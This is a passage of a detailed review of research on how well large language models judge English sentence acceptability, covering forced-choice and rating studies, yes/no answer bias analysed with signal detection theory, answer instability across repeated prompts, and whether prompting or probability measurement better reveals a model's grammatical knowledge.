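Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, repeated the forced-choice experiment with five models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last three came out in 2025. After removing the two duplicates, Liu and Reiter tested all 1,184 sentence pairs, with 50 sessions for each pair. The paper's figure of 150 sentence pairs is the number of contrasts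 in the original sample.

They used three prompts. The first, from Qiu and colleagues, asks the model "to serve as a linguist" and explains the task at some length. The second is much shorter and calls the model a participant in an experiment. The third is worded almost the same as the second, but it puts the instructions in the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the conversation) and the sentences in the user's message.

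With the linguist prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation with people across individual pairs was 0.39, the same as Qiu and colleagues had found for ChatGPT in early 2023. The newer models did somewhat better.

| Model | Correlation with people across pairs | Distance from people's scores by category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.038 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.021 |
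| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.042 |

The last column compares the spread of each model's scores with the spread of people's. Liu and Reiter sorted the contrasts into grammatical categories, worked out how often each judge picked the linguists' sentence in each category, and measured how far the model's scores would have to shift to match people's. Zero would mean the two sets were identical. By this measure Claude was the furthest from people, largely because it agreed with linguists more often than people did, which counts as an error if the aim is to imitate laypeople. People picked the linguists' sentence about 93% of the time, and Claude was often close to 100%.

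Liu and Reiter interpret the high scores as a sign of "over-acceptance". A forced choice cannot show over-acceptance, because the model has to reject one sentence in every pair. The models may also have seen some of the journal's examples in training, along with the linguists' verdicts.

The distance measure compares the overall spread of scores without checking which score belongs to which category, so a model could match people perfectly on it even if different categories were difficult for the model and for people. This is why GPT-3.5 Turbo can have a smaller distance than Claude but a lower correlation. The correlation across pairs is a better guide to whether a model and people give less decisive judgments on the same sentences, although it is less informative when a model is nearly always right, because the model's scores then vary little.

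Changing the prompt made little difference. For GPT-OSS, Llama and Claude, the correlation across pairs changed by at most 0.08, and telling the model to act as a linguist had no consistent effect. The results for the two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are less trustworthy. With each of the two shorter prompts, both models have identical figures for the correlation across pairs, the correlation across categories and the distance from people. Six exact matches are unlikely to occur by chance, so one model's results may have been copied over the other's.

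### Where agreement was weakest

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a doctoral student sorted the items into grammatical categories from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. All five models did worst on binding, which concerns what words such as *himself* can refer to. One of the hardest pairs was *Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself* and the same sentence with *herself*. Jack is asking for permission to do the caring, so *himself* is correct. Liu and Reiter suggest that the models chose *herself* because Sally is the nearer and more prominent name. This is a reasonable guess, but they based it on the worst items and did not test it by varying the sentences. People's choices also varied widely across the binding pairs, so some of the pairs may be hard to read.

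The models also differed from people on quantifiers, words such as *all* and *every*. Some of the models scored higher than people on average but varied more from one sentence pair to the next, while people were fairly consistent. One difficult pair was *The men seem to have all eaten supper* and *All the men seem to have all eaten supper*, which has an extra *all*.

People did worst on ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in. They picked the sentence linguists preferred only about 80% of the time. Both people and the models were very accurate on agreement between subject and verb, and between a noun and a word like *this*.

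Some of these categories are very small. Binding has seven contrasts, quantifiers have three, and the two kinds of agreement have three in total. Another 49 of the 148 contrasts fitted none of the BLiMP categories and were labelled "other". The results for binding are at least consistent across five models, but a finding about quantifiers based on 24 sentence pairs could easily change with a different sample.

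### Other ratings from 2025 and 2026

Lau and colleagues' sentences have been online since 2017, so a model might have seen them in training, perhaps with their human ratings. Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the companion study in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*. They took 75 new sentences from Wikipedia and from 2025 news and books, and used an old translation program to make three damaged versions of each. One damaged version ended "believe that the upper ceiling as a canopy". People and seven models then rated the 300 sentences from 1 to 4. The study mainly tested how seeing a picture first affects the ratings, but one condition had no pictures.

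In that condition, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both had a correlation of 0.89 with people. Two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and InternVL3-8B, reached 0.84 and 0.88. Smaller versions of these two models reached 0.70 and 0.66, and LLaVA-1.5, whose training had not prepared it well to follow instructions, reached only 0.39. High correlations are therefore possible on sentences that were mostly too new for the models to have seen. However, the task was again fairly easy. People gave the original sentences an average of 3.5 and the damaged ones 2.0, so a model could do quite well just by detecting the damage.

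Jang and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures only how similarly two sets of ratings order the sentences. Two models can therefore have similar correlations with people's ratings but use the scale differently. In the scatterplots, GPT-4o put most sentences near 1 or 4, while InternVL3-8B put most near 2 or 3. Their correlations were almost the same, but neither model used the scale as people did. Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the human pattern, although its correlation was slightly lower.

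*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review by one of Jang's co-authors, compares these results with earlier ones. The best correlation was 0.53 in 2017 and between 0.70 and 0.74 in 2020. The earlier studies calculated scores from the probabilities that models assigned to sentences, and used different sentences, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

GPT-4's ratings also followed people's on a pattern much subtler than damage from translation. People find *Who did the custodian unlock the door by admitting?* better than the same question with *while* in place of *by*, though the syntax is the same. One explanation is that a question draws attention to what it asks about, which clashes with putting that thing in a part of the sentence that conveys background information. Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (*For GPT-4 as with Humans*, 2025) tested this idea in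 January 2025 with 144 basic sentences, along with questions or other constructions formed from them.

Researchers asked GPT-4 in one task to what extent each part of a sentence was background information, and in another to rate the acceptability of related constructions on a 7-point scale. The more a part was background, the lower GPT-4 rated a construction that singled it out. An earlier experiment had found the same pattern in people. The result held for new sentences that the researchers wrote, so GPT-4 was unlikely to be repeating published judgments.

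Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5 and found that they mostly told good sentences from bad. But the study compared their ratings with the scores Johnsen expected, which were always 1 or 5, rather than with laypeople's ratings. It is therefore evidence about agreement with a linguist, and doesn't show whether ordinary speakers would have given such extreme ratings.

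In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues concluded that o3-mini-high could not correctly rate sentences for acceptability or explain its ratings. OpenAI released this model in early 2025 and trained it to reason through a problem before answering. The group includes Dentella, Günther and Leivada, who had earlier found ChatGPT's yes/no answers barely better than chance.

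The newest model with published results of this kind is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Searches found no rating or forced-choice study of a model released in 2026.

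## Do models accept ungrammatical sentences, and do their answers waver?

A model can do well in a rating or forced-choice task if it ranks grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. A yes/no question also requires a cut-off, and a model that ranks sentences well may set it so low that it accepts almost everything. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues found that three OpenAI models accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences they saw and often gave a different answer when asked again. Other researchers have since debated whether the models lacked grammatical knowledge or responded badly to the way they were asked.

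### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The test covered eight phenomena, with five good and five bad sentences for each. Some of the examples below are shorter or simpler than the originals.

| Phenomenon | A bad sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attraction | *The key to the cabinets are rusty* | The verb agrees with the nearer noun |
| Anaphora | *The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves* | The pronoun is plural, but there is one foreman |
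| Center embedding | *The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later* | The athlete has no verb |
| Comparatives | *Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did* | It compares a number of couples with one person |
| Intrusive resumption | *This is the book that Kim bought it* | *It* repeats the book |
| Negative polarity items | *The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism* | *Ever* needs a negative word that applies to the main clause |
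| Order of adjectives | *Kim drives a red big car* | *Big* should come first |
| Order of adverbs | *Gary still perhaps drives to work* | *Perhaps* should come first |

Several of these errors are easy to miss. The sentence about Sandra's sister sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it compares, and psychologists study such sentences because people often accept them. So the set is probably harder to judge than a random sample of everyday mistakes.

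The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 in November 2022 and text-davinci-003 in January 2023) and ChatGPT in February 2023. OpenAI had trained all three to follow instructions and had further trained the last two with human feedback. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence, in random order and at default settings, which produced 800 answers per model.

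The 80 human participants were native English speakers. Each judged the ten sentences for only one phenomenon, seeing every sentence ten times, with ten attention checks mixed in. The researchers excluded the answers of another 14 people who failed a check.

### Too many yeses

Half of the sentences were good, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy was 59.0% for davinci-002, 55.6% for davinci-003 and 57.0% for ChatGPT. Together the models did slightly but significantly better than chance, though none beat chance on the bad sentences. People did not differ significantly from the models on the good sentences but did far better on the bad ones.

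All three models said "yes" more than half the time: 60.0% for davinci-002, 89.1% for davinci-003 and 75% for ChatGPT. Together with the accuracy, these figures reveal how often each model accepted good and bad sentences. Suppose that davinci-003 judged 100 of each. It would say "yes" 178.2 times in all, and 111.2 of its 200 answers would be correct. If G is the number of good sentences it accepts and B the number of bad ones, then:

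G + B = 178.2

G + (100 − B) = 111.2, so G − B = 11.2

Solving the two equations shows that the model accepted about 95% of the good sentences (G = 94.7) and 84% of the bad ones (B = 83.5). Its high score on good sentences is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on them.

Dentella and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the yes-bias and call both speculative. The models may have had a built-in tendency to answer "yes" when the answer was unclear, or the bias may have come from their training text, in which grammatical English must vastly outnumber ungrammatical English. The researchers think it unlikely that the models misunderstood the task, since ChatGPT normally warns users when it cannot do something and no warnings appeared. But a model can misread a question and answer it without any warning, so the lack of warnings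 is weak evidence that the models understood the task.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Two judges can get the same accuracy for different reasons. One may barely notice errors, while the other notices them but hesitates to call anything ungrammatical. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes these cases. It assumes that sentences vary in how well formed they seem to the judge. Grammatical sentences seem better formed on average than ungrammatical ones, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts any sentence above some cut-off.

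The measure called d-prime (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. A judge who cannot tell good sentences from bad has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the groups, and a negative value means a lean towards "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the standard formulas:

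d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of good sentences that the judge accepts, and F is the share of bad sentences that it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For davinci-003, d′ is 1.616 − 0.974, or about 0.64, and c is about −1.3. Moving the cut-off changes H and F together but in theory leaves d′ the same.

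The same calculation for all three models gives the figures below. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have with the same d′ but no bias towards either answer.

| Model | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences accepted | d′ | Accuracy | Accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | 59% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | 56% | 63% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | 57% | 59% |

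Davinci-003 had the lowest accuracy but the highest d′, because its strong bias hid some of its ability to tell the sentences apart. The difference in d′ may be due to chance. Dentella and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each phenomenon, got a similar overall figure of 0.63, and found no significant difference between models.

The bias therefore explains only part of the poor performance. Without it, davinci-003 would have gained about seven percentage points and still misjudged more than a third of the sentences. But the researchers' conclusion that the models "are not sensitive" to the violations is too strong, since a d′ above zero shows some sensitivity.

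### How often the answers changed

The study measured instability by counting oscillations and deviations. An oscillation occurs when the model is asked about the same sentence again and changes its answer. The number of deviations is how often the model gave its less frequent answer. If a model says "yes" four times, "no" once and then "yes" five times, it has two oscillations and one deviation. Five yeses followed by five noes make only one oscillation but five deviations, the maximum for ten answers. If the model alternates between "yes" and "no", it has nine oscillations and five deviations.

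Averaged over the three models, the estimated chance of an oscillation was between 18% and 26%, and there were 1.84 deviations per sentence. Davinci-003 was the most stable and davinci-002 the least. Davinci-002's answers to bad sentences were hardly distinguishable from coin tosses. Its previous answer did not help to predict the next, and it had between 2.8 and 3.8 deviations per bad sentence, while a fair coin tossed ten times lands on its less frequent side about 3.8 times on average. The researchers inferred that the model still tended to prefer one answer because the maximum is five deviations, but a fair coin also averages fewer than five.

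A model can give stable answers without understanding the sentences. A program that ignored the sentence and said "yes" at random 95% of the time would change its answer only about 10% of the time. On grammatical sentences, davinci-003's estimated chance of changing its answer was between 5% and 11%. Dentella and colleagues think its bias toward "yes" probably explains its stability.

People's answers were more stable than the models' on ungrammatical sentences, but there was no significant difference on grammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues had expected models to be at least as stable as people, since models do not get tired or distracted. But the default settings add randomness when a model chooses each token. They argue that this should affect only the wording of a reply, not whether it is true. In a yes/no task, however, the first token is usually the whole answer, so randomness can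 turn a "yes" into a "no". Setting the temperature to 0 would remove most of the wavering without giving the model any new knowledge of grammar.

### Did repetition help?

Repeating the same sentences did not improve the models' overall accuracy or make their answers more stable. ChatGPT seemed to get somewhat better on ungrammatical sentences. Davinci-003 improved on grammatical sentences but got worse on ungrammatical ones by the same amount, so its bias toward answering "yes" grew. Davinci-002 got worse on both.

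People became more accurate on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often, but they had a better opportunity to learn than the models did. Each person saw the same ten sentences repeatedly, all testing one rule, and could compare the grammatical ones with the ungrammatical ones, whereas the models received all eight phenomena mixed together. A model also cannot learn from earlier questions unless they remain in its prompt, so in a fresh session the tenth presentation is no different from the first.

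Taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence did not solve the problem. It removes wavering by discarding the less frequent answers, so it exaggerates a model's preference. If a model accepts an ungrammatical sentence seven times out of ten, 70% of its individual answers are wrong, but so is its only majority answer. Yes made up 74.7% of individual answers and 85.0% of majority answers. Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences, where davinci-003 reached 100%, and fell on ungrammatical ones.

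### The same test with C and N

People had pressed C for "correct" or N for "not correct", but the models had given open-ended replies, which the researchers then coded. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reran the test with the wording that people had seen, which added an instruction to the original question: "Respond with C if it is correct, and N if it is not correct." They tested both davinci models again, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

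The yes-bias disappeared for every model except davinci-002. Both davinci models remained near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people on the original labels, some of which Hu and colleagues dispute. (The same paper also compared the probabilities of sentences in minimal pairs, where the davinci models did much better.)

Davinci-003 provides the clearest evidence of the prompt's effect because both studies tested it. Adding one sentence to the prompt removed the model's bias, but it still could not reliably distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In signal detection terms, its criterion shifted a lot but its sensitivity apparently did not. The success of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is harder to interpret because the original study tested neither, so both the model and the prompt were new.

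An experiment on a different task supports the idea that prompts mainly affect the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models decide whether texts were written by AI, with prompts that gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the share shifted the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. Across all 72, the criterion changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. A yes-bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

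### How to count odd replies

The original team objected to how Hu and colleagues scored some replies. The prompt asked for C or N, but one reply was "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War", and another was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". Hu and colleagues dropped the first, which contained neither letter as an answer, and counted the second as C, the correct answer. The original team argued that both should count as wrong, since nobody would accept such replies from a human participant. After recoding them, it again found that people were more accurate than the two davinci models. It also pointed out that GPT-4 had once called a sentence both correct and incorrect.

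The objection to the second reply is convincing, because a model that continues with a sentence about Karen C has probably not judged anything, and the final letter looks like an accident. Dropping the first reply is easier to defend if the aim is to learn how a model judges a sentence when it does answer, but then the share of unusable replies should be reported with the accuracy figure.

Dropped replies made little difference. Hu and colleagues could not code 4% of the davinci models' answers. If a model got 60% of the remaining answers right, counting the uncoded ones as errors would lower its accuracy to 57.6%. This calculation leaves out replies like the second one, which were already in the data. Both teams agree that the davinci models did poorly and the newer models did better.

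Hu and colleagues disagree with the original team about why the newer models improved. The original team noted that its sentences were online, and that people had discussed them on social media, before Hu and colleagues ran their test, so the models might have seen the sentences in training. Neither side has shown that this happened.

### ChatGPT-4 with the original question

The prompt cannot explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4 also did well with the original question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in September 2023. They used the four phenomena that had been especially hard for earlier models: anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity items. ChatGPT-4 was 80.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for people. Bard did about as well as ChatGPT had in February, well below ChatGPT-4.

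ChatGPT-4 did better than people on good sentences, accepting 93.5% of them, but worse on bad ones. It distinguished good from bad much better than the earlier models did, with a d′ of about 2.0, but it still leaned towards "yes", with a criterion of about −0.5. When half the sentences are good, its overall accuracy of 80.3% implies that it accepted about 33% of the bad ones and said "yes" to about 63% of all sentences. The researchers conclude from its above-chance accuracy on bad sentences that it did not have the earlier models' yes-bias, but a model can be biased towards "yes" and still beat chance.

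ChatGPT-4's answers also wavered slightly more than people's. The chance of an oscillation was 12.5% for ChatGPT-4 and 9.6% for people, a significant difference. The two did not differ significantly in deviations per sentence (1.03 and 0.81), or in accuracy when the researchers counted only each judge's most frequent answer to a sentence. With repetition, ChatGPT-4 improved on grammatical sentences and got slightly worse on ungrammatical ones, while people improved on both. Dentella and colleagues conclude that a larger model narrows the gap with people but does not close it. However, they acknowledge that ChatGPT-4 may have seen the sentences before, and OpenAI had changed more than the model's size.

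### Do language models generally prefer "yes"?

Outside grammar, the bias often goes the other way. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models on questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Without instructions or examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three of the four leaned towards "no" on another. Adding two worked examples also sometimes reversed the bias. On average, instruction-trained models were less biased than their base versions.

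Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a preference for "no" in five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about legal texts. In English, all five models chose the negative answer more often when Braun turned a choice between two named options into a yes/no question. GPT-4o gave 70% more negative answers after this change. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

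The answer format can produce a similar shift when models judge statements of value. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models supported 74.5% of statements when answering on a continuous scale but 60.7% when limited to "yes" or "no". Models do not accept every sentence when they rate grammar either, since those in Johnsen's study typically gave ungrammatical sentences a 1 or 2 out of 5.

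Some newer models still have these biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favored "yes" and others "no", including models trained to reason before answering.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate three reasons a model might answer "yes": it favors the word itself, it favors whichever option the prompt lists first, or it tends to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang gave ten recent models moral dilemmas and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. The prompts also varied the order of the options, and some replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

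Different models had different biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a preference for "no". Most of this came from the word "no" itself (−0.70) and the rest from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no" (−0.08), but with neutral labels it strongly favored the affirmative answer (+0.42). Reversing the question and the order of the options would not have revealed this preference.

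Huang's distinctions also help explain the C-and-N result. In that prompt, "correct" was still the affirmative answer and came first. If davinci-003 had favored affirmative answers or the first option, its bias should have persisted. The more likely causes of the bias are the word "yes" and the freedom to reply in any form, but Hu and colleagues changed both at once, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

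### Correcting for the bias

One remedy is to move the cut-off. Bhatt and Ivanova used questions for which "yes" and "no" should be equally common. On 80% of the questions, they measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each model on average, then removed that difference from its answers to the remaining 20%. The correction nearly eliminated the bias and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% of its original value, depending on the questions and prompt. The paper says the correction was added to "yes", but that would worsen a yes-bias, so the signs in that sentence must be reversed.

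A second method worked less well. The researchers measured each model's preference for "yes" without a question and subtracted that instead. In some cases this overcorrected, leaving a bias in the opposite direction that was larger than the original. A model's bias depends on the question it is answering, so measuring the bias without a question is unreliable.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) avoided the need for a cut-off by asking a model about each sentence of a minimal pair separately and comparing the probabilities of "yes". If a model gave "yes" a probability of 95% for the good sentence and 84% for the bad one, it would accept both, but White and Arase would count the pair as correct because the good sentence has the higher probability. A constant bias towards "yes" raises both figures and so does not affect the result. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities,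 and it does not show whether the model would call either sentence ungrammatical.

Neither method can give a model sensitivity it lacks. In White and Arase's comparison, Gemma-4-E4B, a small 2026 model, scored 56.4% on sentences with common words.

Researchers who cannot remove a bias can still choose a score that reveals it. The study of probability operators scores a model by its accuracy on "yes" questions or on "no" questions, whichever is lower. Scored this way, davinci-003 would get about 17% on the 80 sentences instead of 56%.

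### Yes/no tests of newer models

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages, including English, had grammar or spelling issues. Each language had 50 good sentences and 50 with an error. A "yes" meant the sentence was bad, the reverse of the 2023 question, so a preference for the word "yes" would make a model reject too many sentences. But the models leaned towards accepting, reporting an error in 45% of the sentences when half contained one. A preference for "yes" therefore cannot be the only reason models accept bad sentences.

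The models' accuracy in this test was very low, largely because professional linguists wrote the sentences to trick models and kept only those that at least two of five test models misjudged. They then selected the hardest sentences for each language. The researchers scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. The median model scored −0.02. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36, and Claude Fable 5 was the only other model above 0.3.

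Models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on errors that the linguists had written but not selected for difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the top score, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy if it missed errors and raised false alarms equally often. The low scores on the main test therefore do not mean that current models cannot recognise ordinary errors.

The selection also makes the size of the lean toward acceptance hard to interpret. Burkert and colleagues argue that the lean is real because, in most languages, the linguists had more trouble finding good sentences that models wrongly rejected than bad sentences that models wrongly accepted. But some models leaned toward rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the good sentences, so it reported an error about 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 caught 72% and accepted 62%, so it also rejected slightly too many sentences.

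Some of the models' mistakes may reflect ordinary usage. The labels follow the official written standard of each language, and the linguists based many items on errors that native speakers often make. Accepting such a sentence counts as a mistake, even if many speakers would accept it too.

Letting a model reason before answering usually helped. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with the most reasoning, but Grok 4.20's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%. Replies that could not be classified as "yes" or "no" had almost disappeared, making up less than 0.03% of the total, and the researchers counted them as wrong.

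The models' answers still wavered between runs. When Burkert and colleagues ran each model three times at its default temperature, its best and worst accuracy in a given language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what they expected from sampling noise. They therefore used a temperature of 0 for their main results. The answers may waver less on ordinary sentences, since the linguists deliberately chose sentences that are hard for models to judge.

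## Should researchers ask a model for its judgment or measure its probabilities?

Adding one sentence to a prompt removed davinci-003's bias towards "yes", so a model's answers depend partly on how researchers phrase the question. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences requires no question, and many computational linguists prefer to test grammar that way. Their critics reply that researchers ask people for their judgments, so measuring something else in a model cannot show that it judges sentences as people do.

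### What a question demands

To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model needs more than a knowledge of grammar. It must understand the word "grammatical", work out that it should reply "yes" or "no", and apply what it has learned about English to a sentence quoted inside a question. If it fails at any of these, it may answer incorrectly even though it has learned the rule. Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children and call these extra requirements task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, but a test that required them to speak would not show that they understand the word.

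Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models for judgments with measuring their probabilities. They tested six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The others came from OpenAI and included the two davinci models that Dentella and colleagues tested. The syntax tests used 735 minimal pairs, such as *Every child has studied* and *Every child have studied*. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities within each pair. They also asked about each sentence separately ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?"), and in another task they showed the model both sentences and asked which was better. Two more tasks tested how the models predicted single words, such as whether *arrow* or *interview* was the more likely ending for *The archer released the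 …*. Each question came in three versions.

Measuring probabilities was at least as accurate as asking for a judgment in almost every comparison, and the few exceptions were in tasks about single words. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less closely the answers matched the probabilities. In a small follow-up in Chinese, however, davinci-003 picked the better sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but assigned it the higher probability only about 60% of the time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that a model has failed to learn the rule.

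The single-sentence task gave measuring probabilities an advantage, because the good sentence only had to score higher than the bad one. When asked for its judgment, a model had to favor "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one, so a bias towards either answer lowered its accuracy.

### Size and training

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands hurt smaller models more. They used 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The grammar test had 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP and further pairs based on Dentella and colleagues' sentences. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in a pair, and also asked the model which was "more grammatically correct", presenting them in both orders.

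Measuring probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking for judgments, and the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the grammar test, the evidence for this narrowing is modest, only just passing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046). In two of the five families the gap hardly changed, because models of every size did little better than chance when asked. The narrowing was clearer in a test of word prediction (p = 0.005). None of the models had been trained to follow instructions, and the grammar test used only one wording, so the study doesn't show how much less accurate asking would be with a chat model.

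Asking a larger model for its judgment can be more accurate than measuring its probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry*. Measuring worked better in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and asking worked better in the rest.

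Training matters as well as size. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods on the full BLiMP set of 67,000 pairs. The table gives the accuracy of four of these methods for two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 79.6% | 77.1% |
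| Do the same, but put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Show both sentences and ask for A or B | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| Ask about each sentence and compare the probabilities of "Yes" | 73.6% | 88.9% |

The last method, the "Yes" comparison, was the least accurate of the four for the base model and the most accurate for the instruction-trained one. With it, the instruction-trained model slightly exceeded the 88.6% accuracy that people achieved by majority vote. A constant preference for "Yes" doesn't affect this method or White and Arase's similar one, but it could lower accuracy in Hu and Levy's single-sentence task. Asking for A or B did worse partly because the models tended to favor one letter. On a Chinese benchmark, the best method for every model was to put the statement about acceptability before each sentence and measure the probability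 of the whole text. Ide and colleagues found that this whole-text method and the "Yes" comparison did well on different constructions, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

### When probabilities mislead

A low score based on probabilities can also be misleading. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether 17 instruction-trained models could tell where emphasis belongs. After *Who did Phil give a book to?*, the natural answer is *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR*, not *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator*. Both answers are grammatical, so the test concerns how well a sentence fits its context. It used 282 pairs and eight ways of marking emphasis, including capitals, bold and italics.

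Pasternak's scoring canceled out any constant preference for one answer, and the smaller models still did worse when asked, so answer bias cannot be the only reason that asking fails in small models. But the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time when shown both sentences, far more often than its probabilities favored the right one.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type without a reason, which makes the probabilities of such sentences a poor guide. This rarity matters less when the sentences are part of a question. To test this, he replaced the usual marks with strings of random symbols. Accuracy fell under both methods, but less when models chose between two sentences than when he compared probabilities. Choosing was significantly more accurate in 12 of 34 comparisons, up from 5 with ordinary marks. Accuracy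 on yes/no questions about single sentences stayed close to chance, so the advantage depended on showing the model both sentences. The same problem could affect grammar tests that use odd example sentences, though Pasternak did not test this.

### The Dentella sentences in pairs

As part of the debate over method, Hu and colleagues reanalysed the 80 sentences from the 2023 study. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence to form a minimal pair, such as *The key to the cabinets are rusty* and *The key to the cabinets is rusty*, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences.

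The davinci models were right only 59% and 56% of the time when asked for their judgments, but measuring their probabilities gave accuracy at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding. People also did badly on center embedding, judging only 47.1% of those sentences correctly.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with people's answers. For each sentence, they subtracted its counterpart's surprisal from its own. People tended to accept a sentence more often when this difference was lower, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci-002 and −0.67 for davinci-003.

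These are strong correlations, but they cover good and bad sentences together. Suppose a model gave every good sentence the same advantage over its counterpart, while people accepted every good sentence 90% of the time and every bad one 20% of the time. The correlation would be a perfect −1, but we could not use the model's probabilities to tell which bad sentences people find more tolerable. In fact, about 43% of people accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which the original study had labelled as bad. Separate correlations for good and bad sentences would show whether the probabilities capture differences in acceptance within each group.

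### Do the pairs apply a double standard?

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella object that the reanalysis compared sentences within pairs, whereas people had judged single sentences. Fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study, because Hu and colleagues had to write the counterparts and also added new items. Leivada and colleagues also found that no single surprisal cut-off separated the good sentences from the bad ones well.

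Signal detection theory shows how much the task can affect accuracy. A judge with a d′ of 2 and no bias would be right about 84% of the time on single sentences, but about 92% of the time when choosing between a good sentence and an unrelated bad one. The advantage can be even larger in a minimal pair, because the words the sentences share affect both in much the same way. The models' near-perfect scores on pairs therefore do not show that they matched or outperformed people who judged one sentence at a time.

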